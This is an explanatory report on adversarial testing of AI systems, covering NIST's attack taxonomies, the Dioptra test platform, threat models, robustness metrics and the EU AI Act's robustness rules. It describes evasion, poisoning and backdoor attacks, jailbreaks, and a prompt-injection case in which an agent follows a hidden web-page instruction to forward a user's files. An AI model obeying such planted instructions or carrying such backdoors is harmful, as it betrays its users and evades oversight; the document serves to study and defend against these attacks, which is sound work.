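# Testing AI systems against attacks that degrade their performance: platforms, methods and what the results mean

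## What performance-degrading attacks are and who tests for them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Many of these attacks are meant to degrade a system's performance, so that it gives wrong answers, answers too slowly or stops answering. Developers, buyers and public agencies can run the same attacks themselves on a test platform, which is software that attacks a model under recorded, repeatable conditions and measures the effect. One such platform is Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and standards.

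### A misread stop sign

A program that names the traffic sign in a camera image is built from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its makers collect many pictures, attach the right name (the label) to each, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside the program until its answers fit the labels as closely as possible. This process is called training, and the finished program is called a model. This model is a classifier because it sorts images into a fixed list of classes. The makers also keep some labelled pictures out of training to use as a test set. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it names correctly.

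An attacker can stick a small, coloured, printed patch on a stop sign so that drivers still see a stop sign but the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference text on the subject, counts this error among the well-known failures of computer vision. It also mentions altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and high-security systems that misidentified people wearing glasses.

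Suppose the model correctly identifies 950 of the 1,000 pictures in the test set. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy without an attack, is 95%. A tester then alters every picture with one stated attack, within a stated limit on the size of the change, and the model identifies 400 correctly. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 40%. The degradation is the difference between the two accuracies, 55 percentage points.

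That 40% is an upper limit, because the attack's failure to find a damaging change for 400 pictures does not prove that none exists. A better attack, or the same one with more computing time, might lower the figure to 30% or to zero, and no further attack can raise it. A weak attack therefore produces a high robust accuracy, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the model resists attacks well or was poorly tested.

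Testers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The same run can give very different rates, depending on what counts as an attempt and as a success. In the example, if the 50 pictures that the model misread from the start stay wrong, the attack has spoiled 550 of the 950 correct answers, a rate of 58%. If all 1,000 pictures count as attempts and all 600 wrong answers as successes, the rate is 60%. If the attacker needed the answer "speed limit" and got it for 190 of the 950, the rate is 20%.

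Models also fail when no one is attacking them. Snow on a sign or a new make of camera can produce pictures that no longer resemble those used in training, which researchers call a distribution shift. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) treat resistance to such changes as non-adversarial robustness and distinguish it from adversarial robustness. The distinction matters for testing because an attacker searches for the pictures the model handles worst, which weather does not do. A good result in snow is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist adversarial patches.

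### Where the attacks strike

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. The change may be faint noise in a digital image, which a person would hardly notice, or something physical and plainly visible. NIST gives the example of stray road markings that could send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. Images are the classic target, but researchers have also built evasion attacks on text classifiers and on systems that detect malware, malicious PDF files and network intrusions.

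An attacker can also make a model misread stop signs by corrupting the data it learns from, for instance by adding pictures of stop signs labeled "speed limit". This is called a poisoning attack. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the July 2024 announcement of Dioptra, uses this example. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first cases of poisoning to programs that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and to spam filters, in 2008. In a related attack, model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's internal numbers directly. A supplier of ready-made models could do this, and so could a participant in federated learning, in which many parties train one model together by sending updates to a central server.

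Poisoners have different goals, which affect what a tester will see. Some want the model to perform badly on everything, which lowers its clean accuracy. Others want errors on a few chosen inputs. Others plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small yellow square. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs.

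In an energy-latency attack, the attacker ties up computing resources by sending inputs that make the model do far more work than usual. An attacker can do this with only the ability to submit queries. The answers may all be correct, but they arrive late or cost ten times the normal amount, and other users have to wait. Accuracy is therefore of little use as a measure, and testers have to record time, energy or money.

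Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, in order to divert the model from its user's task. It is a problem especially for agents, which are language models with tools for acting in the world, such as a web browser or a command line. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's files to a certain address, and the agent forwards them. As in evasion, the attacker works through the input, but an evaded classifier misidentifies its input, whereas the agent reads the text correctly and follows the attacker's instruction. The agent may also produce a good summary, so a tester needs to measure both the attack success rate and the utility under attack, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes during an attack.

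### Attacks that leave performance intact

Test platforms also run attacks that do not degrade performance. NIST's *Motivation*, a page of the Dioptra documentation, names three broad categories of attack on predictive models: evasion, poisoning, and "Privacy or Oracle" attacks. In the third category, the attacker queries the model and studies its outputs. The attacker may then be able to tell whether a certain person's record was in the training data (membership inference), rebuild parts of that data (reconstruction), infer general facts about it (property inference), or build a working copy of the model (extraction).

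These attacks don't reduce the model's accuracy. A hospital's diagnostic model could score as well as usual on its test set while a membership inference attack revealed who had been a patient. Useful tests measure what the attacker gains: how much more often than chance the attacker guesses membership correctly, how closely a rebuilt record matches the real one, and how often a stolen copy of the model agrees with the original. A good copy can also help an attacker degrade the original's performance, because the attacker can use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

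Misuse differs from performance-degrading attacks in that the model works well and a person uses it for a bad purpose. When NIST released Dioptra, it addressed misuse in a separate draft guidance document issued the same day. That document covers harms such as biological weapons development, offensive cyber operations and the generation of child sexual abuse material.

Jailbreaks overlap awkwardly with performance-degrading attacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is wording that gets past the refusal. A tester who uses the refusal rate as the metric can record a successful jailbreak as a drop in performance. But only the safeguard has degraded, and the result is dangerous because the rest of the model still works. A less capable model would do less harm after a jailbreak, whereas a less capable stop-sign classifier would not be safer. Figures for degradation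 and misuse therefore do not belong on one scale, even when the same software produced both.

### NIST's taxonomies

Much of this vocabulary comes from a series of NIST documents, and it has changed between editions. The earliest, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), drew on more than a dozen surveys to arrange the field's concepts under attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent, but the taxonomy made them a separate category because the outcome also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted. This is still a good reason to measure an attack's effects instead of inferring them from its name. The 2019 text was still a draft when NIST withdrew it on 8 March 2023, on the appearance of a successor. It is now of historical interest only for its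 terms, such as "oracle".

NIST published a full edition of the successor in January 2024 and replaced it in March 2025 with the edition by Vassilev and colleagues. That edition separates predictive AI, such as the sign classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the model) to black-box (access only to its outputs). Attacks on predictive AI have three main goals. An availability attack disrupts timely and reliable access to the system, an integrity attack makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information. For generative AI, the edition adds misuse as a goal.

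The 2025 edition also added an index that numbers each attack. In a presentation of the new edition, Vassilev said the index allows fine-grained references to attacks and mitigations and should help companies build products that check compliance. Testers can use it to specify which attack they ran, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, rather than reporting only "a poisoning test", which could mean half a dozen things.

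| What the attacker works through | Name in the 2025 index | Identifier | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to a finished model | Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |
| The same, without inside knowledge | Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 | Integrity |
| Training data | Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability; for generative AI also integrity |
| Training data, for chosen inputs | Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity |
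| Training data and a trigger | Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy |
| Computing resources | Energy-latency | NISTAML.014 | Availability |
| Material that a language model reads | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Answers to queries | Extraction, reconstruction, membership and property inference | NISTAML.031 to .034 | Privacy |

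The index uses "indirect prompt injection" for what many people call prompt injection, which is also what the definition above describes. It has a separate entry, listed under misuse, for plain "prompt injection" (NISTAML.018), so the same term can refer to different tests in different reports.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November 2026. It builds on the earlier series under a new number, SP 2400-102e2026. In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and their mitigations, with a new index for such attacks beside the general one. The bulletin also uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", but the subject is the same. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, and its wording and numbering may change after that. A test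 report written now should therefore cite the edition along with the identifier, and for most purposes the 2025 edition is safer to cite.

These documents supply names and categories but no measurements of risk. Tabassi and colleagues explicitly did not try to quantify likelihoods or consequences, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. Finding out how an attack affects a particular system still requires running it on that system.

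### Red teaming and platform tests

Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice. Without proofs, these defences need to be tested, and the tests need to be repeated because a new attack can suddenly defeat a defence that worked before.

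Red teaming is the older practice. In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation, with permission, much as a real intruder would. The term has since widened. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes that the definition also includes adversarial methods and, often, a controlled environment and collaboration with others. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* objected that the order's definition goes well beyond security. The flaws need not be security flaws, and the testers need not behave like attackers. "We red-teamed the model" may therefore describe anything from a month of determined intrusion to a questionnaire about offensive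 outputs, so the first question is what the team was looking for.

A platform test is narrower. The tester chooses a known attack, a model and a data set, and the software applies the attack to every item in the same way. The result is an error rate, such as 600 errors in 1,000 pictures. Another tester can repeat the run, swap in a different defence and compare the results. NIST says it designed Dioptra this way because attacks, defences, model architectures and data sets combine in too many ways for one-off experiments to cover. The platform lets researchers change one part at a time while keeping a record.

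Unlike such a run, people searching freely can notice something odd, follow it up, combine two weaknesses or invent an attack that no library contains. They usually produce a list of failures, which shows that each failure is possible but not how often it happens. If a team of ten finds 30 ways to mislead a chatbot in a week, nobody knows whether 40 exist or 40,000, and a team that finds nothing may have been unlucky or tired. A platform measures with some precision the attacks someone thought to include, but it misses the rest. It probably makes sense to let people search first and then turn what they find into a repeatable test that can also be run on the next version of the model. The distinction between the two methods is also less clear than it was, since testers can now use a language model to do the searching.

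### Who asks for such tests

In the United States, the official push for testing came from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told NIST, among other tasks, to write guidelines for AI red-teaming and help make testing environments available. On 26 July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free open-source software that it said responded to the order's clause on testing. NIST intended it for buyers as well as developers. Government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses could use it to check a developer's claims about a system's performance and to learn how often and under what circumstances the system would fail.

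The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The 2023 order is therefore no longer a current reason to test, but NIST evidently kept working on Dioptra after the revocation. The software's documentation refers to the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, which came out two months later.

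The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in *Article 15*, published by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, these systems include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. They must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model errs), confidentiality attacks and model flaws as things to guard against where appropriate. It does not name energy-latency attacks or prompt injection,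 but its general wording about performance seems wide enough to cover both.

The Act's vocabulary can mislead technical readers because Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, but deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Adversarial robustness, as machine learning researchers use the term, is therefore mostly a cybersecurity requirement in this law. Nolte and colleagues aim to close this gap between legal and technical language. They examine Article 15 together with Article 55, which concerns general-purpose AI models, and conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance. They also find shortcomings in the provisions. One difficulty is clear from the text of Article 15 itself, which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no attack.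 It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage.

Article 15 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems placed on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025.

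One reason for the delay is that member states were slow to set up arrangements for governance and conformity assessment. Another is that the technical standards, which would give "appropriate" a testable meaning, are late. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, has appeared since, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

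## Stating what the attacker can do

Until the European standards appear, nobody prescribes which attacks a high-risk system must withstand, so testers have to decide for themselves what the attacker can do, and their choice can decide the result. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 30% of pictures when it may change each colour value only slightly, and on 95% when it may change each value four times as much. A reader learns very little from either figure without knowing how much the attack was allowed to change.

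The limit on how much an attacker can change an input also affects how models rank against each other. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores each model at a single limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied that limit in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Under one common way of measuring changes, 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places in the ranking.

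A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness needs one so that an experiment can contradict the claim. "Our classifier is robust" is hard to test because it sets no limits on the attacker. A critic can trivially refute it by replacing the whole picture, and the developer can dismiss any refutation as unfair. A single run can disprove a more specific claim, such as "Our classifier keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker with full knowledge changes no colour value by more than 8/255". An attack outside the stated limits may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not refute the claim.

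### Goal, knowledge and capability

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer, which is harder to get. Often only one kind of error helps the attacker. Someone who sends malware needs a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless file sets off an alarm, so a tester who counts both errors is not measuring how often the attacker succeeds.

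An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from full (white-box) to little or none (black-box). NIST's 2025 taxonomy places grey-box attackers in between. They may know the model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers that training sets), or they may have data similar to the training data. Such an attacker can train or download a substitute model, use full knowledge of the substitute to prepare altered inputs, and send them to the real target, hoping they also work there. This is called a transfer attack, and it requires no trial queries to the target.

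The term "black-box" is too vague on its own to describe an attacker's access. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) separates what the attacker knows about a model from what the model's interface returns. One interface may return only the top label, another a score for every class, and a third an explanation that exposes gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input value. Gradients can give an attacker far more information than a label alone, even though the parameters stay secret. A threat model should therefore list exactly what a query returns.

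NIST lists the attacker's capabilities as control over the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the test inputs, along with query access. For an evasion test, the tester has to describe the test inputs and query access in more detail. The tester has to say which inputs the attacker starts from, since a spammer who must deliver one particular message has a harder task than one who only needs to get some message through. The tester also has to set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and the number of queries the attacker is allowed.

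Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) studied attacks in which the attacker sees only the label the model chooses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack named RayS typically needed 328 queries to reduce its change to the image to 8/255, and in 244 of them the model gave the answer the attacker wanted to avoid. Another attack, HopSkipJump, typically needed 3,591 queries, and 1,789 of them got that answer. On a social media site that filters banned images, each upload flagged in this way could lose the attacker an account. A useful query budget therefore limits both the total number of queries and the number flagged. For instance, a budget of 500 queries, with at most ten flagged, would rule out a typical run of either attack.

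### The two standard measures

Carlini and colleagues give two common formal definitions of robustness. One is the expected worst-case loss within a perturbation budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an unaltered input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the source of such pairs, in practice the test set. The altered input is $x'$, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer to it. $D(x,x')$ is the distance between the two inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The loss $L$ grows as the answer gets worse. For each input, the maximum is the loss under the most damaging change that the budget allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over all inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the error rate under the best possible attack, and 1 minus that rate is the true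 robust accuracy.

The other measure is the average smallest change that causes an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

$A_{x,y}$ is the set of altered inputs that count as successes. For an untargeted attack, it contains every $x'$ with $f(x')\neq y$. For a targeted attack, it contains every $x'$ with $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The minimum is reached at the success closest to the original.

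Suppose five pictures need changes of at least 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps before the model misreads them, where 0 means it misreads the unchanged picture. The average smallest change is 6 steps. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps fails only on the last two pictures, so robust accuracy is 40%. It would be 60% with a budget of 4 and 20% with a budget of 12. If the last picture needed 54 steps instead of 14, the average would rise to 14 steps while robust accuracy at 8 stayed at 40%. Scionis and colleagues therefore plot robust accuracy against the budget. The curve's height at a budget of $\varepsilon$ is the robust accuracy, and the area under the curve equals the average smallest change.

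### What 8/255 means

For images, $D$ is usually a norm, a rule that turns many changes into one number. The L-infinity norm ($L_\infty$) is the largest change to any single value. Most colour images store a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Models usually work with these values divided by 255, so a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 on the original scale. A pixel with the values 120, 200 and 4 can then range from 112 to 128 in red, 192 to 208 in green and 0 to 12 in blue, where the range stops at 0 because values cannot be negative.

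The attacker can do this to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Most values have 17 possible settings, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate pictures, far too many to try. The loss under any actual attack is therefore only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Likewise, the smallest change that an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true smallest change, so errors in either measurement make the model look more robust than it is.

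Other norms limit the attacker in different ways. $L_0$ counts the values that change, $L_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes, and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A small, bright sticker far exceeds 8/255 under $L_\infty$ but has a low $L_0$ count. A budget therefore needs to be stated with its norm. For example, a budget of 0.5 under $L_\infty$ is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, but under $L_2$ it allows about 2.3 steps per value in a CIFAR-10 picture if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

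### How much the attacker knows

Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and tell testers to assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out from queries. Fresh randomness at every query meets these conditions, but an attacker can recover a fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

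A practical reason to assume a white-box attacker is that robustness to one implies robustness to less informed attackers, while the reverse does not follow. Security researchers take this so much for granted that *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) calls an attacker who does not know the defence "naïve". Full knowledge can also be realistic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika, a Google model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could have prepared a white-box attack.

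In other settings the assumption is far-fetched. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or query it. Blind changes are more practical because they need neither gradients nor queries, so a resource-intensive defence against gradient-based attacks may prevent little.

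Testing weaker attackers also shows how much secrecy protects a model. By changing ten bytes, Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika in about 90% of cases when they had its parameters, but in only 35% when they had to prepare the attack on a single copy trained from a different random start. Preparing it on several copies raised the rate back towards the white-box level. It seems best to run both tests and report both figures, because a defender who saw only the 90% would miss the benefit of private retraining, and one who saw only the 35% would overrate it.

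Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect of knowing only whether the target has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image models, with $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacker prepared each attack on either undefended or defended substitute models. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points, using the defended substitute of middling robustness.

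| Target models | Mean of nine attacks, undefended substitute | Mean of nine attacks, defended substitute | Strongest attack, undefended substitute | Strongest attack, defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 | 46.9 | 30.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 8.1 |

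Attackers do best when their substitute model matches the target, defended or undefended. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes. A tester who did the same would report a loss of 4.6 points for the defended CIFAR-10 models, when an attacker with a defended substitute could easily cause a loss of 17.2. The robustness of the defended substitute made little difference.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness about a defence can harm security, but their figures suggest that the harm is small. They used game theory to compare an attacker who knows whether the target has a defence with one who has to guess. Knowing helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 points. The gain was small because an attacker who has to guess can assume there is a defence and will usually be right. This small gain is fairly good evidence for Kerckhoffs' principle.

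### Small changes and real attackers

A budget such as 8/255 is convenient to compute, but few attackers have a reason to stay within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found more than fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it within a norm-bounded budget. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, but found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video, since the viewers don't mind. Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but changes most images by a large amount under any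 of these norms.

Gilmer and colleagues prefer to describe attackers by what they must preserve when they change an input. An attacker may need the result to be indistinguishable from the original, to keep its content, merely to look unsuspicious, or to carry a payload such as working malware. Some attackers, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone, face no such limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested content-preserving attacks on the best defence then available for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Altering only the background around each digit reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the picture, with no knowledge of the model, produced an error after a median of six queries.

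"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower the model's accuracy on such pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them.

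Goodfellow also co-wrote a reply to this criticism with Carlini and colleagues a year later. They concede that norm-bounded attackers are unrealistic and that passing such a test does not imply robustness to real ones, but argue that a model that fails the test will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is convincing when real attackers can do everything the norm-bounded attacker can, and more. For example, a person who uploads a digital photograph can slightly change every pixel and can also crop it or draw on it. The argument is weaker when real attackers cannot make those small changes.

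Tabular data is a good example. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network intrusion detector. One of its inputs is the state of each connection, which comes from a fixed list and is recorded as a row of zeros with a single 1. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. No network traffic could produce such a record. When the researchers forced the altered records back into valid form, the rate fell to 42.9%. A2PM, which makes only changes that the table's rules allow, then cut accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. The detector was fragile, as Carlini and colleagues would predict, but the 81.8% did not measure how fragile, because it included records that could not occur.

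Testing with impossible attacks can also make a system look more robust than it is. Silva and colleagues' software gives little weight to invalid records, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. In the software's worst-case setting, the detector scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against the unconstrained attacks but 13 against the suitable ones, so discounting invalid attacks does not replace running valid ones.

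Malware is the opposite case, because attackers can often make large changes without any drawback. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a thousand altered bytes inside a comment are no more conspicuous than ten, and a malicious file remains malicious as long as it runs. The file format is what limits the attacker. A PDF typically has to begin with certain bytes, and a damaged internal structure may stop the file from opening. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases when the attack ignored these constraints, but the attack needed 13 when it respected them. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes to measure how difficult an attack is, but they don't assume that real attackers keep the number small.

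### A threat model for an aerial-image classifier

Suppose a planning authority uses a classifier to sort aerial photographs into ten land-use classes, and sends an inspector wherever the classifier detects a building site on protected land. The authority's threat model could be as follows.

The attacker is a landowner who wants the classifier to put a picture of a building site into any other class; errors on other pictures do not count. The attacker knows the architecture, the training method and every defence, and has similar public photographs, but lacks the parameters and must prepare attacks on substitute models, both defended and undefended. A second run, meant to find the worst case, also gives the attacker the parameters. Before the survey flight, the attacker can lay printed sheeting in any printable colours over at most 5% of the ground in a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which is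 3,276 pixels. The sheeting cannot cover the building works and must fool the classifier at every flight height and sun angle in the test set. The attacker may also send 20 photographs to the authority's public demonstration page, which returns only the top class. The attacker cannot touch the training data, the source code, the servers or the digital photographs. A separate run allows $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, but only for comparison with published results. The authority claims a robust accuracy of at least 80% on 400 pictures of building sites when the attacker lacks the parameters, and any attack within these limits that brings accuracy below 80% refutes the claim.

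## Choosing a test platform and setting up the experiment

The planning authority could test its claim with one script that loads the 400 pictures of building sites, alters them and counts the classifier's errors. The first result would probably be sound. Problems usually start a few weeks later, when one person has changed the attack's settings, another has retrained the model, and nobody knows which versions produced the 76% in the draft report. Test platforms exist largely to prevent this confusion. They do not make attacks stronger, and some include no attacks, so the tester has to choose the attacks as well as the platform.

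### How Dioptra runs a test

Dioptra is a web application that testers install on their own computer or server and control through a browser or from Python. NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, a page of the documentation, presents it mainly as a way to run custom code in an orderly, repeatable fashion. The code has to be in Python, and getting from code to a result takes five steps. For the authority's classifier they would go like this:

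1. The tester writes Python functions. The authority needs functions to load the photographs, load the classifier, alter the photographs, collect the classifier's answers and compute its accuracy.
2. The tester registers these functions as tasks in a plugin, which is a collection of Python files, and declares a type for every input and output. The perturbation budget is a number, for instance, and the altered photographs are an array.
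3. The tester defines an entrypoint, which is a reusable workflow. Its core is the task graph, a short text file that lists the tasks and shows which output feeds which input. The entrypoint also has parameters, such as the budget and the name of the attack, whose values stay open until the run.
4. The tester creates an experiment, which is a container for related workflows and their runs, and attaches the entrypoint to it.
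5. The tester starts a job, which is one run of the entrypoint with every parameter filled in. The job waits in a queue until a worker, a process with the necessary software and hardware, is free to execute it.

A new installation has two workers, one for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, the two best-known libraries for building neural networks. Both workers run on ordinary processors. Most attacks on images run far faster on graphics processors (GPUs), so the authority would probably want to add a GPU worker before running large experiments.

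A job produces metrics and artifacts. A metric is a number attached to one step of the job, such as the robust accuracy that the last task computes. An artifact is an object that the job saves to disk, such as a trained model or a set of altered pictures. As NIST's *Entrypoints* explains, a later job can take an artifact as input, so the authority can train a classifier once and attack the same saved copy in every run. Saving the altered pictures is also useful because a colleague can then run the classifier on them and recount its errors without repeating the attack, or look at them to check whether the sheeting covers the building works, which the threat model forbids.

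### What the checks and records add

Before a job runs, Dioptra can check that the declared types match along the task graph. If the graph passes text to a task that takes a table of data, Dioptra flags the mismatch, so the tester doesn't discover it hours into the run.

Type checks don't catch every mistake, though. Suppose the photographs reach the attack with colour values from 0 to 255, but the tester has entered the budget as 8/255, which is meant for values from 0 to 1. The attacker can then change each value by only about 0.03, and the classifier will look almost perfectly robust. The job still passes the type check because the budget is a number and the photographs are an array, as declared. To catch this mistake, the tester has to add a check to the tasks, such as one that stops the attack task if any colour value exceeds 1.

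Dioptra also keeps snapshots, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines as specific versions of a resource, such as a plugin, an entrypoint or an artifact. Dioptra tracks the history of each experiment and its inputs too, so there is a record of where each result came from, called its provenance. If a supplier disputes the 76%, the authority can find the job behind it, see which budget and which version of the attack code it used, and run it again with one thing changed.

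Dioptra records only what passes through it. If the attack code generates its own random seed, the seed can change from run to run without the change being recorded. The same is true of a data set in a shared folder or a model accessed through a supplier's web address. The tester can make the seed a parameter and save the data as an artifact, but for a remote model can only write down the version and the date.

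Dioptra runs only the attacks that the tester plugs in. An installation tests for poisoning, for example, only if someone has supplied a poisoning attack. One tester could run a single weak attack on a classifier and another could run twenty strong ones, and both could truthfully write that they had tested it with Dioptra, so a reader can learn something about the record-keeping from that statement but nothing about the attacks.

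Dioptra is fairly young: open development began in 2022, and it remained an alpha version until its release in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST's *Dioptra*, the project's page in the public index of Python packages, listed 1.1.0 as the current release in May 2026. The page suggests using Dioptra for audits and for giving a red team access to models in a controlled environment. Users have to log in, but the page describes finer access controls as "coming soon", and the documentation lists only one group of users, named "public". An auditor with confidential models from two competing suppliers should therefore probably run two separate installations for now.

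### Attack libraries and other platforms

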